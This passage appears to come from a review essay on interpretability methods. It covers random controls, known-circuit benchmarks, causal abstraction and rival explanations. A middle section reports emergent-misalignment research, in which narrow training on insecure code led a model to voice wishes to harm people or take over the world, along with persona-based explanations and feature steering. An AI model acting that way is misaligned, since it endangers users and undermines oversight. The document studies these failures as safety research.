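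Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have tried for centuries to distil Go into instruction books, with little success, and any short list of rules leaves out much that would improve a player's game. Recognising objects seems to be more like Go. Researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed versions were not readable. Much of the difficulty comes from the world itself. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song features red ones, but no general principle produces these facts.

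Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying a network's architecture, loss, learning rule and the source of its data. They suggest that neuroscientists should likewise ask how the brain learns before asking how it works. A genome contains at most about six billion bits, many of them redundant, so the rules for building a brain may be far shorter than a description of what an adult brain has learned.

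They also doubt that a complex network has an equivalent of temperature and pressure, which summarise a gas in a few numbers. Atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They accept that a simplified model may work for a limited task such as controlling eye movements. The reduced model of the rat's cortical neuron is consistent with this, since it holds for the touch of a single whisker.

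Knowing a network's recipe can be very useful. For example, researchers can use the finding that noise which grows with a unit's activity produces separate modules to build a modular network. But knowing the recipe isn't enough to predict what a particular network will do. Someone who knew the training code for the grid-cell networks would still have had to run them to find out which developed grids. And if the data matter as much as Lillicrap and Kording say, the recipe includes a vast collection of data that nobody can summarise.

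### The case for top-down study

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a similar argument about AI safety in a 2025 commentary for AI Frontiers. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had called for more work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network through its detailed internal mechanisms. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that large models are complex systems, like the weather. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists seldom explain behaviour neuron by neuron.

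The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation, or about a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to compress the weights by a factor of about a billion. Some argue that if this were possible, a much smaller model would probably have been enough. Compression also loses the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Supporters of this approach also cite earlier studies. A 2020 study tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a network's decision. Some maps barely changed when the researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the units behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but those units explained the model's behaviour less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

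Interpretability researchers have answered similar arguments by saying that they don't need a complete explanation. A small share of a model's circuits may produce most of its behaviour, and serious deception would probably require coordination across much of the network, which should make it easier to detect. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is lying can also ignore how it chooses between "is" and "was". These replies are convincing against the argument from compression, which shows only that no short explanation covers everything. They are less convincing about unusual cases, since a partial explanation may leave out the circuit that matters. High-level descriptions have the same weakness, since a paragraph about a model's character omits even more than a diagram of its circuits.

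Hendrycks and Hiscott also disagree with the forum post about what to study. They favour representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns of activity across many units, and cite its use to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. This approach is top-down because the researcher starts with a trait such as honesty, but it still depends on activations, which the forum post dismissed along with weights. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) describes a similar starting point. He wants to know about a model's goals and beliefs, and values work on modular addition only if it helps answer such questions.

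### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had trained a language model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests. The model then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on a narrow bad behaviour causes bad behaviour much more widely.

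This result surprised even the researchers, who had chosen the data, the loss and the learning rule themselves. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all of Anthropic, offer an explanation in terms of character. In their account, a model first learns to predict text from a huge collection, and to do this well it learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Later training, in which developers reward good answers in dialogues, selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each new training example then acts as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

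Bayes' rule roughly describes this. Suppose a model initially assigns the made-up probabilities below to three possible characters for the Assistant, and is then given an example of the Assistant writing insecure code that nobody asked for.

| Character | Starting probability | Chance of writing the code unasked | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 98% | 0.1% | 12% |
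| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 63% |
| Careless | 1% | 20% | 25% |

A malicious character would also behave badly in other situations, so the change spreads beyond code. But if the user asks for insecure code, all three characters might be equally likely to write it, and training on it would not change their probabilities. Consistent with this, the model did not become broadly misaligned when researchers added such a request to the prompts and trained on the same code. They call this technique inoculation prompting.

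In a follow-up study, OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. Using sparse autoencoders, they found several features that became more active in the misaligned versions of the model. One feature affected the behaviour most strongly, and they could increase or reduce the misalignment by turning it up or down. In ordinary text, this feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the narrow training seems to have strengthened a feature the model already had.

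These findings support the top-down view because the explanation is about a character, which a list of changed weights would not have suggested. The researchers also knew what to look for only because others had already observed the behaviour. But the findings also count against step 4 of the forum post's argument, because a direction in the activations controlled a broad and important change in behaviour. The post's author could reply that the feature represents text about villains and not villainy itself, but that makes little practical difference if turning it down makes the model safer.

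### What persona accounts predict

Marks and colleagues also predict that training a model to say "I don't know" when it is hiding its instructions will make the Assistant more willing to lie in general, whereas training it to say that it can't reveal them will not. They expect that adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data will improve the Assistant's behaviour. A 2026 study that increased the share of text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI found that behaviour changed in the predicted direction.

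The account also predicts that the internal representations of the Assistant's traits come mostly from the first stage of training. Researchers have found a direction that separates assistant-like characters from others, even in models that haven't yet had any assistant training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes for emotion were as accurate in models without this training as in models with it. This fits the prediction, but doesn't show that the Assistant's behaviour depends on the same representations. Marks and colleagues add that representations kept from the first stage may be easier to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

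Evidence against the account is harder to specify. Language models make mistakes that no person would make, such as saying that 3 + 5 = 8 is incorrect and then correcting themselves in the next sentence. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the model simulating a character badly. They may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the account and strange behaviour counts as poor simulation, few observations could refute it. They do describe one kind of output that would count against it, in which the model serves a purpose other than portraying the character, as if a novelist were hiding coded messages in the dialogue.

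Other writers find the same picture less reassuring. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the Assistant as a patchwork of fragments from many speakers, which may include values that no developer intended. A reader of the forum version of *the persona selection model* asks whether the account will still hold when developers use more computing power for reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks, than for learning to predict text. Marks and colleagues also leave this open.

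Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested how far a trait spreads with numbers instead of descriptions. They trained five language models on unsafe answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice there and in other domains. They did the same for sycophancy, or excessive flattery. A second language model judged the answers. The two rates followed a simple rule:

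Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes 1.28. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. For medical and do-it-yourself advice, one line fitted all five models and many training settings with an R² of 0.97. Changing the strength of weight decay, a common way of limiting how much a model learns, mostly moved models along the line without changing its slope.

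The rule works less well for a model that the researchers left out when fitting the line, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. In one pair of domains, one model had a slope of 0.16, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. A developer could therefore use the line for a first estimate but would have to check it on each new model.

The method as described so far needs no information about the inside of the network, but Mukherjee and colleagues could change the slope by choosing which layers to train. The slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Suppose α is −0.6 in both cases and the model gives unsafe medical advice 90 per cent of the time. The rule then predicts unsafe do-it-yourself advice 58 per cent of the time with the steeper slope and 45 per cent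 with the shallower one. If the model has learned the behaviour only weakly, the steeper slope predicts less unsafe do-it-yourself advice than the shallower one for the same α.

For unsafe advice, training the last layers gave a lower slope in all ten pairs of domains and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. Where a network learns something can thus affect its overall behaviour, which a purely external description would miss. Sycophancy, however, spread almost completely to the other domains whichever layers the researchers trained, so a developer can't assume that a method that limits the spread of one trait will do the same for another.

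## Testing whether an explanation is reliable

The rule for how far unsafe advice spreads was less accurate for a model that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. An explanation of a network's internal parts can fail in the same way, and in other ways that a good fit hides. Researchers can look for these failures by running the method on an untrained network, trying it on a network whose mechanism they already know, changing the network as the explanation suggests, using new kinds of input, and searching for rival explanations that do equally well.

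### Untrained networks as controls

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. If each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, 1,000 comparisons on pure noise will produce about 50 false positives.

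*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on artificial networks has similar problems. In one example, a probe did better than chance at separating positive from negative film reviews, using activations from a language model with random weights.

Repeating the whole analysis on a network of the same design with random weights shows how much of a method's score is due to training, because the random network has learned nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a method scores 0.90 on the trained network and 0.85 on the random one, while guessing scores 0.50. The method beats guessing by 0.40 on the trained network, but 0.35 of this comes from the network's design and the data, and only 0.05 from training.

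One control may do unusually well or badly, so researchers need several. They can then calculate

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (1 + number of controls)

If 20 controls all score lower than the trained network, p is 1/21 = 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and in some versions replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described what activates each feature, then used the description to judge whether the marked words in other examples activate it. For the largest Pythia model, the scores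 for the trained and randomised versions overlapped.

In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random input vector, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the randomised models did so well because a word with a fixed input vector produces similar activations each time it appears, even with random weights, so an autoencoder can find a direction for it. For example, one feature from an untrained model responded to the word "trainers". Its description began with people who train others, but one of its strongest examples was about running shoes.

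Only the trained models had features that covered many words and still fitted their descriptions, a difference that the average score missed. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how many different words each feature responds to. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one word and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. It rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the randomised ones.

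The similar scores are therefore evidence against the scoring method, but not necessarily against the features. How similar the scores are also depends on the network. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider for small Pythia models, and earlier studies found clear differences in one-layer language models and in models trained on chess games.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, the autoencoder's directions stayed at their random starting points. In another, training could adjust the directions but had to keep each one's cosine similarity with its starting point at 0.8 or above. The table shows results for one autoencoder design on the language model Gemma-2-2B.

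| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near random start | Directions fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

At detecting a concept, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.22 above guessing, which scores 0.50, and the one with fixed random directions scored 0.19 above it. Some features will match a concept by chance when there are tens of thousands to choose from. Interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed near their starting points.

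Full training usually helped. Across three layers and two designs, it was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for detecting concepts and 20 of 30 for changing facts. But a score of 0.72 alone is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found a network's real features. The right control depends on the claim, since a comparison with random weights tests whether the network learned something and a comparison with random directions tests whether the autoencoder's training found something.

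### Networks with a known mechanism

A method can pass its controls and still give the wrong answer. To check whether it does, researchers need to test it on a network whose mechanism they already know. Jonas and Kording ran a similar test of neuroscience methods on a microprocessor.

For transformers, researchers can write a short program and use a compiler called Tracr to turn it into weights. These weights look unlike those of an ordinary network, so the benchmark InterpBench provides networks with more natural weights and activations that keep the program's circuit, meaning the set of components and connections that produce a behaviour. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on this with 84 circuits and 163 labelled components, and tests whether AI agents can work out what each component does. The agents are told where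 the circuit is, so a good result wouldn't show that they can find one.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used ten InterpBench networks to test a common measure called faithfulness. To calculate it, a researcher keeps a proposed circuit intact, replaces the signals on all other connections and compares the network's output with its normal output. The replacement signals can be taken from a different prompt, averaged over many prompts or set to zero.

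The researchers made rival circuits of the same size by replacing anywhere from one connection to 75 per cent of the connections in the known circuit. They called a circuit better if it matched the intact network's answers more often on 100 new prompts. They counted how often the worse circuit of a pair scored better on faithfulness.

| Replacement signals | Errors in pairs with the known circuit | Errors in pairs of rivals |
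|---|---|---|
| From another prompt | 0–9.3% | 0.7–16.3% |
| Averages | 0–15.6% | 1.1–21.6% |
| Zeros | 0–77.2% | 8.4–70.2% |

Each range covers the ten networks. In one network, choosing by faithfulness with zeros gave the worse circuit in 71.7 per cent of pairs that included the known circuit. The chosen circuit's agreement with the network was on average 61 percentage points lower than the other's. The first row probably looks better than it should, because the researchers also used signals from other prompts to decide which circuit was better. But this can't explain errors as large as those with zeros.

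Korznikov and colleagues tested four sparse autoencoder designs on synthetic data with known features. They generated activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 features, with an average of 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of entries for each input, recovered 43 per cent.

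When all the features were equally common, this fourth design recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so it would have looked successful on that test alone. But on activations from a real language model, partly random versions did nearly as well as the fully trained one, as with the other designs.

A method can pass a known-answer test because the test is easier than the real problem. The features in the artificial data, for example, were independent, unlike those in real networks. Researchers can also adjust a method until it works on a particular benchmark. Failing a test is more informative than passing one, because a method that misses a mechanism in a simple network is unlikely to find one reliably in a complicated network.

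### Interventions and dormant pathways

A correct explanation should predict what happens when someone changes the network. Researchers should state beforehand which outputs will change, in which direction, and which will stay the same. A correct prediction shows that the changed part can affect the behaviour, but not that it does so on ordinary inputs.

In the French-text example, setting one direction to its French value changed the output, but only by activating a unit that never varies on ordinary texts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They called such a route a dormant pathway and reported cases in language models choosing between two names or recalling facts.

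To detect the illusion, a researcher can split the direction into a part that affects later layers and a part that does not, then copy each part separately from one text to another. In the example, only unit v affects later layers, and it is 0 for both French and English texts. Copying v alone therefore changes nothing, although copying the whole direction changes the output.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers some explanations that seem sensible. They also attribute the illusions in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions.

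A direction can include a part that doesn't affect the output and still be a good description. Suppose two units both equal x, but only one of them affects the output. Copying that unit alone has the same effect as copying the sum of the two, because it also carries x on ordinary inputs. The French direction fails this check, since copying only the part that affects the output doesn't have the same effect as copying the whole direction. Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method entirely, and they describe a successful case in which earlier work had shown where to look.

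Interventions can also mislead by changing the conditions in which the rest of the network operates. Let an output be

y = ReLU(x + b − 5)

Another part of the network always supplies b = 5, so on ordinary inputs y is ReLU(x). A researcher who claims that y depends only on x is right about those inputs. The claim passes a test that replaces b with its average, 5. But if the test replaces b with zero, y is 0 for every x up to 5, and the claim seems to fail.

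Geng and colleagues call this context distortion. They found signs of it in four language-model tasks with previously studied circuits. In one task, the model has to complete a year so that it is later than a year given earlier in the prompt. When pairs of rival circuits were compared, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 4.4 per cent of pairs if signals were replaced with those from another prompt, and in 53.4 per cent if they were replaced with zeros.

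No replacement value was safest in every case. In the task of choosing between two names, using averages led to errors in 33.9 per cent of pairs that included the published circuit, while using zeros led to errors in 3.9 per cent. Researchers who use only one type of replacement may therefore be measuring how well a circuit works with that replacement.

The same problem affects programs that search for circuits automatically. Geng and colleagues compared circuits from four such programs. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness, even when the researchers used signals from other prompts. Restoring some of the intact network's signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors, which is good evidence that context distortion contributes to such errors. But the researchers selected those 100 cases, so the rate may not hold for errors in general.

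### Predictions in new conditions

An explanation may describe the inputs used to develop it more than it describes the network. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish an explanation's accuracy on the data available when it was proposed from its fruitfulness, meaning its success on later data. That success is much stronger evidence when researchers have looked for cases that could prove the explanation wrong than when they have only collected more data of the same kind.

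Suppose a language model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. One explanation is that it compares numbers, and another is that it adds the typical length of a war to the starting year. Both explanations could correctly predict that the model will choose a later year in a thousand other sentences about wars.

A better test would replace "war" with "dynasty". If the model uses typical lengths, its predictions should shift towards later years, because dynasties usually last longer than wars. If it only compares numbers, changing the word should make little difference.

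Friedman and colleagues' simplified transformers matched the originals on familiar bracket patterns but not on new ones. Geng and colleagues' easier test would not reveal this type of failure, because its new prompts were of the same kind as the old ones.

An explanation can also be tested on a new network. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that most studies of circuits examine a single model, often at one point in training, so they can't show whether its circuits recur in other models. In one study of words with several meanings, the layers containing the most important attention heads varied between training runs.

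A researcher can also protect a weak explanation by adjusting it after each failed test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the physicist David Deutsch, therefore prefer explanations that are hard to vary. The persona account of language models is vulnerable to this kind of adjustment because its supporters can attribute an unexpected answer to a badly simulated character. Researchers can limit such adjustments by writing down their predictions before the experiment.

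A failed prediction doesn't always mean the original explanation was wrong, because the network may use one mechanism on familiar inputs and another on new ones. If so, the researcher can keep the explanation for the familiar inputs but has to drop any claim that it covers the new ones.

### Causal abstraction

The tests so far examine one explanation at a time, so two explanations that contradict each other might both pass. To check for this, researchers need a precise definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm, which causal abstraction provides. The researcher chooses an algorithm, matches each of its variables with a part of the network, and tests whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

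Take a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1:

h1 = ReLU(A + B)  
h2 = ReLU(A + B − 1)  
y = h1 − 2·h2

A value of y above 0.5 counts as 1, and anything else counts as 0.

| A, B | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether at least one input is 0, and outputs 1 if both are true. We can match the first check to h1, where any positive value means true, and the second to h2, where 0 means true.

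To test whether the network matches the algorithm, we run the network on (1, 0) but replace h2 with its value from (1, 1). In the algorithm, this changes the answer to "is at least one input 0?" from yes to no, so the output should become 0. In the network, h1 is still 1 and h2 is now 1, so y is −1, which counts as 0. This replacement is called an interchange intervention, and the share of such interventions with matching results is the interchange intervention accuracy. The accuracy here is 1, because the network and the algorithm agree for every pair of inputs and both variables.

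A rival algorithm for XOR checks whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, and outputs 1 if either is true. This network doesn't use that algorithm. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce identical hidden activations, so nothing in the hidden layer could represent "only A is 1". The test can therefore reject an algorithm even when all its outputs are correct.

### Rival explanations that pass

Trained networks are often less clear-cut. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three units each. It was small enough to check every candidate explanation of certain kinds. The same two algorithms both matched the network perfectly. They found 159 ways in total to match the algorithms' variables with groups of units, all with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.

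Méloux and colleagues also searched for circuits directly and found 85 parts of the network that could each compute XOR without the rest. A single circuit could have several consistent interpretations too. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. By analogy, they say explanations of this network are not identifiable under the usual criteria.

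Méloux and colleagues compared explanations that made different claims about a network's computation, even though they had the same purpose and simplified the network in the same way.

Larger networks show signs of the same problem. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a network that classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. A circuit of six of its 16 attention heads had an AUC of 0.953, while 200 random sets of six heads averaged 0.869. Eight of the random sets did at least as well as the circuit. If the same proportion holds for all 8,008 possible sets, about 320 would do at least as well. Some of these sets probably overlap or contain similar heads, so they need not all be conflicting explanations.

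Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a case in which two research groups studied the same small model and gave explanations that each seemed valid but described inconsistent mechanisms. Lange and colleagues' clusters also disagreed, but that was because some of their measures concerned what drives a unit and others what it affects.

Other searches have found a single best circuit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares how GPT-2 small and five models of the same design choose between two names. The five models differ from one another only in their random starting weights. In each of them, exactly one pair of the 144 attention heads was sufficient for the task, while GPT-2 small needed three heads.

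In the same study, 30 recurrent networks learned to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. All reached 100 per cent accuracy, but the smallest sufficient circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. So a circuit that is unique in one network may not appear in another network with the same behaviour. The counts also depend on how well a circuit has to perform to be called sufficient. In ten of the recurrent networks, the size of the smallest circuit changed during training while accuracy stayed the same.

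### Mappings that can fit almost anything

In these examples, the parts of the network that matched an algorithm's variables were simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm.

A flexible mapping from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables can calculate those variables itself. If a hidden layer has different activations for every input, the mapping can work like a lookup table, with one entry for each set of activations giving the variables' values. The network then doesn't have to calculate them. The small XOR network avoids this problem because two of its inputs have the same hidden activations.

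As a control, Sutter and colleagues also tested flexible mappings on language models with random weights. These models couldn't choose correctly between two names, but the mappings still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent for an algorithm that makes this choice correctly. A perfect score on this test is therefore not enough to show that a model uses the algorithm, since an untrained model can get the same score.

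Most researchers restrict mappings to directions, which are linear. This rules out lookup tables, but it assumes that networks store information in directions. If a network stores something in a more complicated way, a linear mapping will miss it. Sutter and colleagues argue that causal abstraction alone gives no principled way to choose how complicated a mapping may be.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends different remedies depending on why several explanations fit. If explanations are so flexible that many fit, researchers should restrict the kinds they allow. If the network has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour, they should use a wider range of interventions. Asking fewer questions can't help, because any explanation that answers all the original questions correctly also answers any subset of them correctly. If several explanations remain, researchers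 should report them all instead of picking one.

### Whether prediction and control need uniqueness

Méloux and colleagues also discuss one reply to their results, that an explanation may only need to support prediction or control. An engineer who wants to know when a network will fail doesn't need to know which of two equivalent circuits produces the failure, as long as both lead to the same prediction.

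When several explanations survive testing, the choice between them doesn't matter if they agree about the planned use. Suppose a network contains two copies of a circuit, either of which is enough to produce an ability. One researcher says that copy 1 is responsible, and another says copy 2. Both explanations predict the network's ordinary outputs perfectly, so either can be used for prediction. But both are wrong for a developer who wants to remove the ability, because deleting either copy leaves the other to produce it.

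A practical approach is to list the explanations that pass the other tests and compare what they predict for the planned use. Choosing between them is necessary only if the predictions differ, and the next experiment can then test where they differ. In this case, that experiment is to delete both copies.

Practical usefulness isn't enough for someone who wants to know which algorithm a network really uses, because the evidence then has to rule out every rival explanation. Useful methods also still need the other tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that a method can do well on a useful task without doing better than a random control, as several of the partly random autoencoders did.

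### Simplicity and other virtues

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include simplicity in a list of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They give three ways to measure it:

- **Parsimony** is the number of things the explanation refers to.
- **Conciseness** is the length of its description.
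- **Complexity** is the length of the shortest program that could generate it.

Different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently. An explanation with one component that follows a table of 10,000 entries is more parsimonious than one with five simple logic gates, but far less concise. A list of the first 10,000 digits of π is long, but a short program can generate it. Researchers who claim that their explanation is simple should therefore say which measure they used.

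Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define hard-to-vary explanations mathematically. They score an explanation by taking the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed data and subtracting the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score.

For example, suppose an explanation takes 50 bits to describe and gives the data a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Its score is −100 − 50 = −150. Adding an exception for some awkward cases raises the probability to 2⁻⁹⁰ but takes another 20 bits, so the score falls to −160 and the exception isn't worth adding. If the exception took only 5 bits, the score would rise to −145, and the original explanation would not have been hard to vary.

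Preferring shorter explanations partly solves the problem of flexible mappings if we count the mapping as part of the explanation, because a lookup table with a million entries then makes the explanation very long. However, the result depends on how we measure length and how much weight we give it. We also can't use length to choose between two copies of the same circuit, because they are the same size. Méloux and colleagues found many conflicting circuits that are both accurate and minimal.

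Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote their framework for mechanistic interpretability, so they require a valid explanation to refer to real parts of the network and give a step-by-step causal account. Most coarse models would fail this requirement, however well they predict. The framework's other criteria still apply, since a coarse model can be simple, hard to vary and successful on new data.

### The cost of testing

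Some of these tests take little computation because researchers can shuffle labels, or randomly rotate one layer's activations, without retraining the network. Controls that involve retraining the method take much more. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so 20 controls would take about ten days.

Checking every possible rival explanation soon becomes impossible as the number of components grows. *Same behavior, different mechanism* tests all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential attention heads in each language model. Testing every pair of the 144 heads requires 10,296 combinations, but testing sets of every size would require about 2 × 10⁴³. In a large network, researchers can only show that they searched in a sensible way and found no rival.

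According to the study, the work needed to check a claim also grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference to be detected, so a difference one tenth as large takes about 100 times as much work. Researchers therefore have to decide which tests matter most for the claim they want to make. Exploratory work, which only suggests ideas for later experiments, may not need any of these tests yet.

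### The tests applied to the three methods

The table shows what a pass would look like for each method, with the failure it is most prone to in the last row.

| Test | Unit probing and lesions | Derivative analysis | Coarse models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained control | The probe is much more accurate on the trained network than on networks with random weights. | The modules or channels are much clearer than in untrained or shuffled networks. | An equally flexible model can't fit random networks just as well. |
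| Known answer | The method finds the units or directions that somebody built in, and few others. | The method finds the modules or channels that somebody built in. | The model recovers the rule that somebody built in, as well as its outputs. |
| Intervention | Changing the unit or direction has the predicted effect, through a route that ordinary inputs use. | The derivatives predict the effects of changes large enough to matter. | Changing a quantity in the model has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the full network. |
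| New conditions | The unit or direction has the same meaning on different kinds of input. | The same structure appears in derivatives taken at different kinds of input. | The model predicts behaviour outside the range used to fit it. |
| Uniqueness | No other unit or direction explains the results equally well. | Other reasonable measures of the same effects give the same groups. | Models with other mechanisms fail where this one succeeds. |
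| Most likely failure | The network carries the information but doesn't use it. | The result holds for small changes but not for large ones. | The model matches the behaviour but has the wrong mechanism. |
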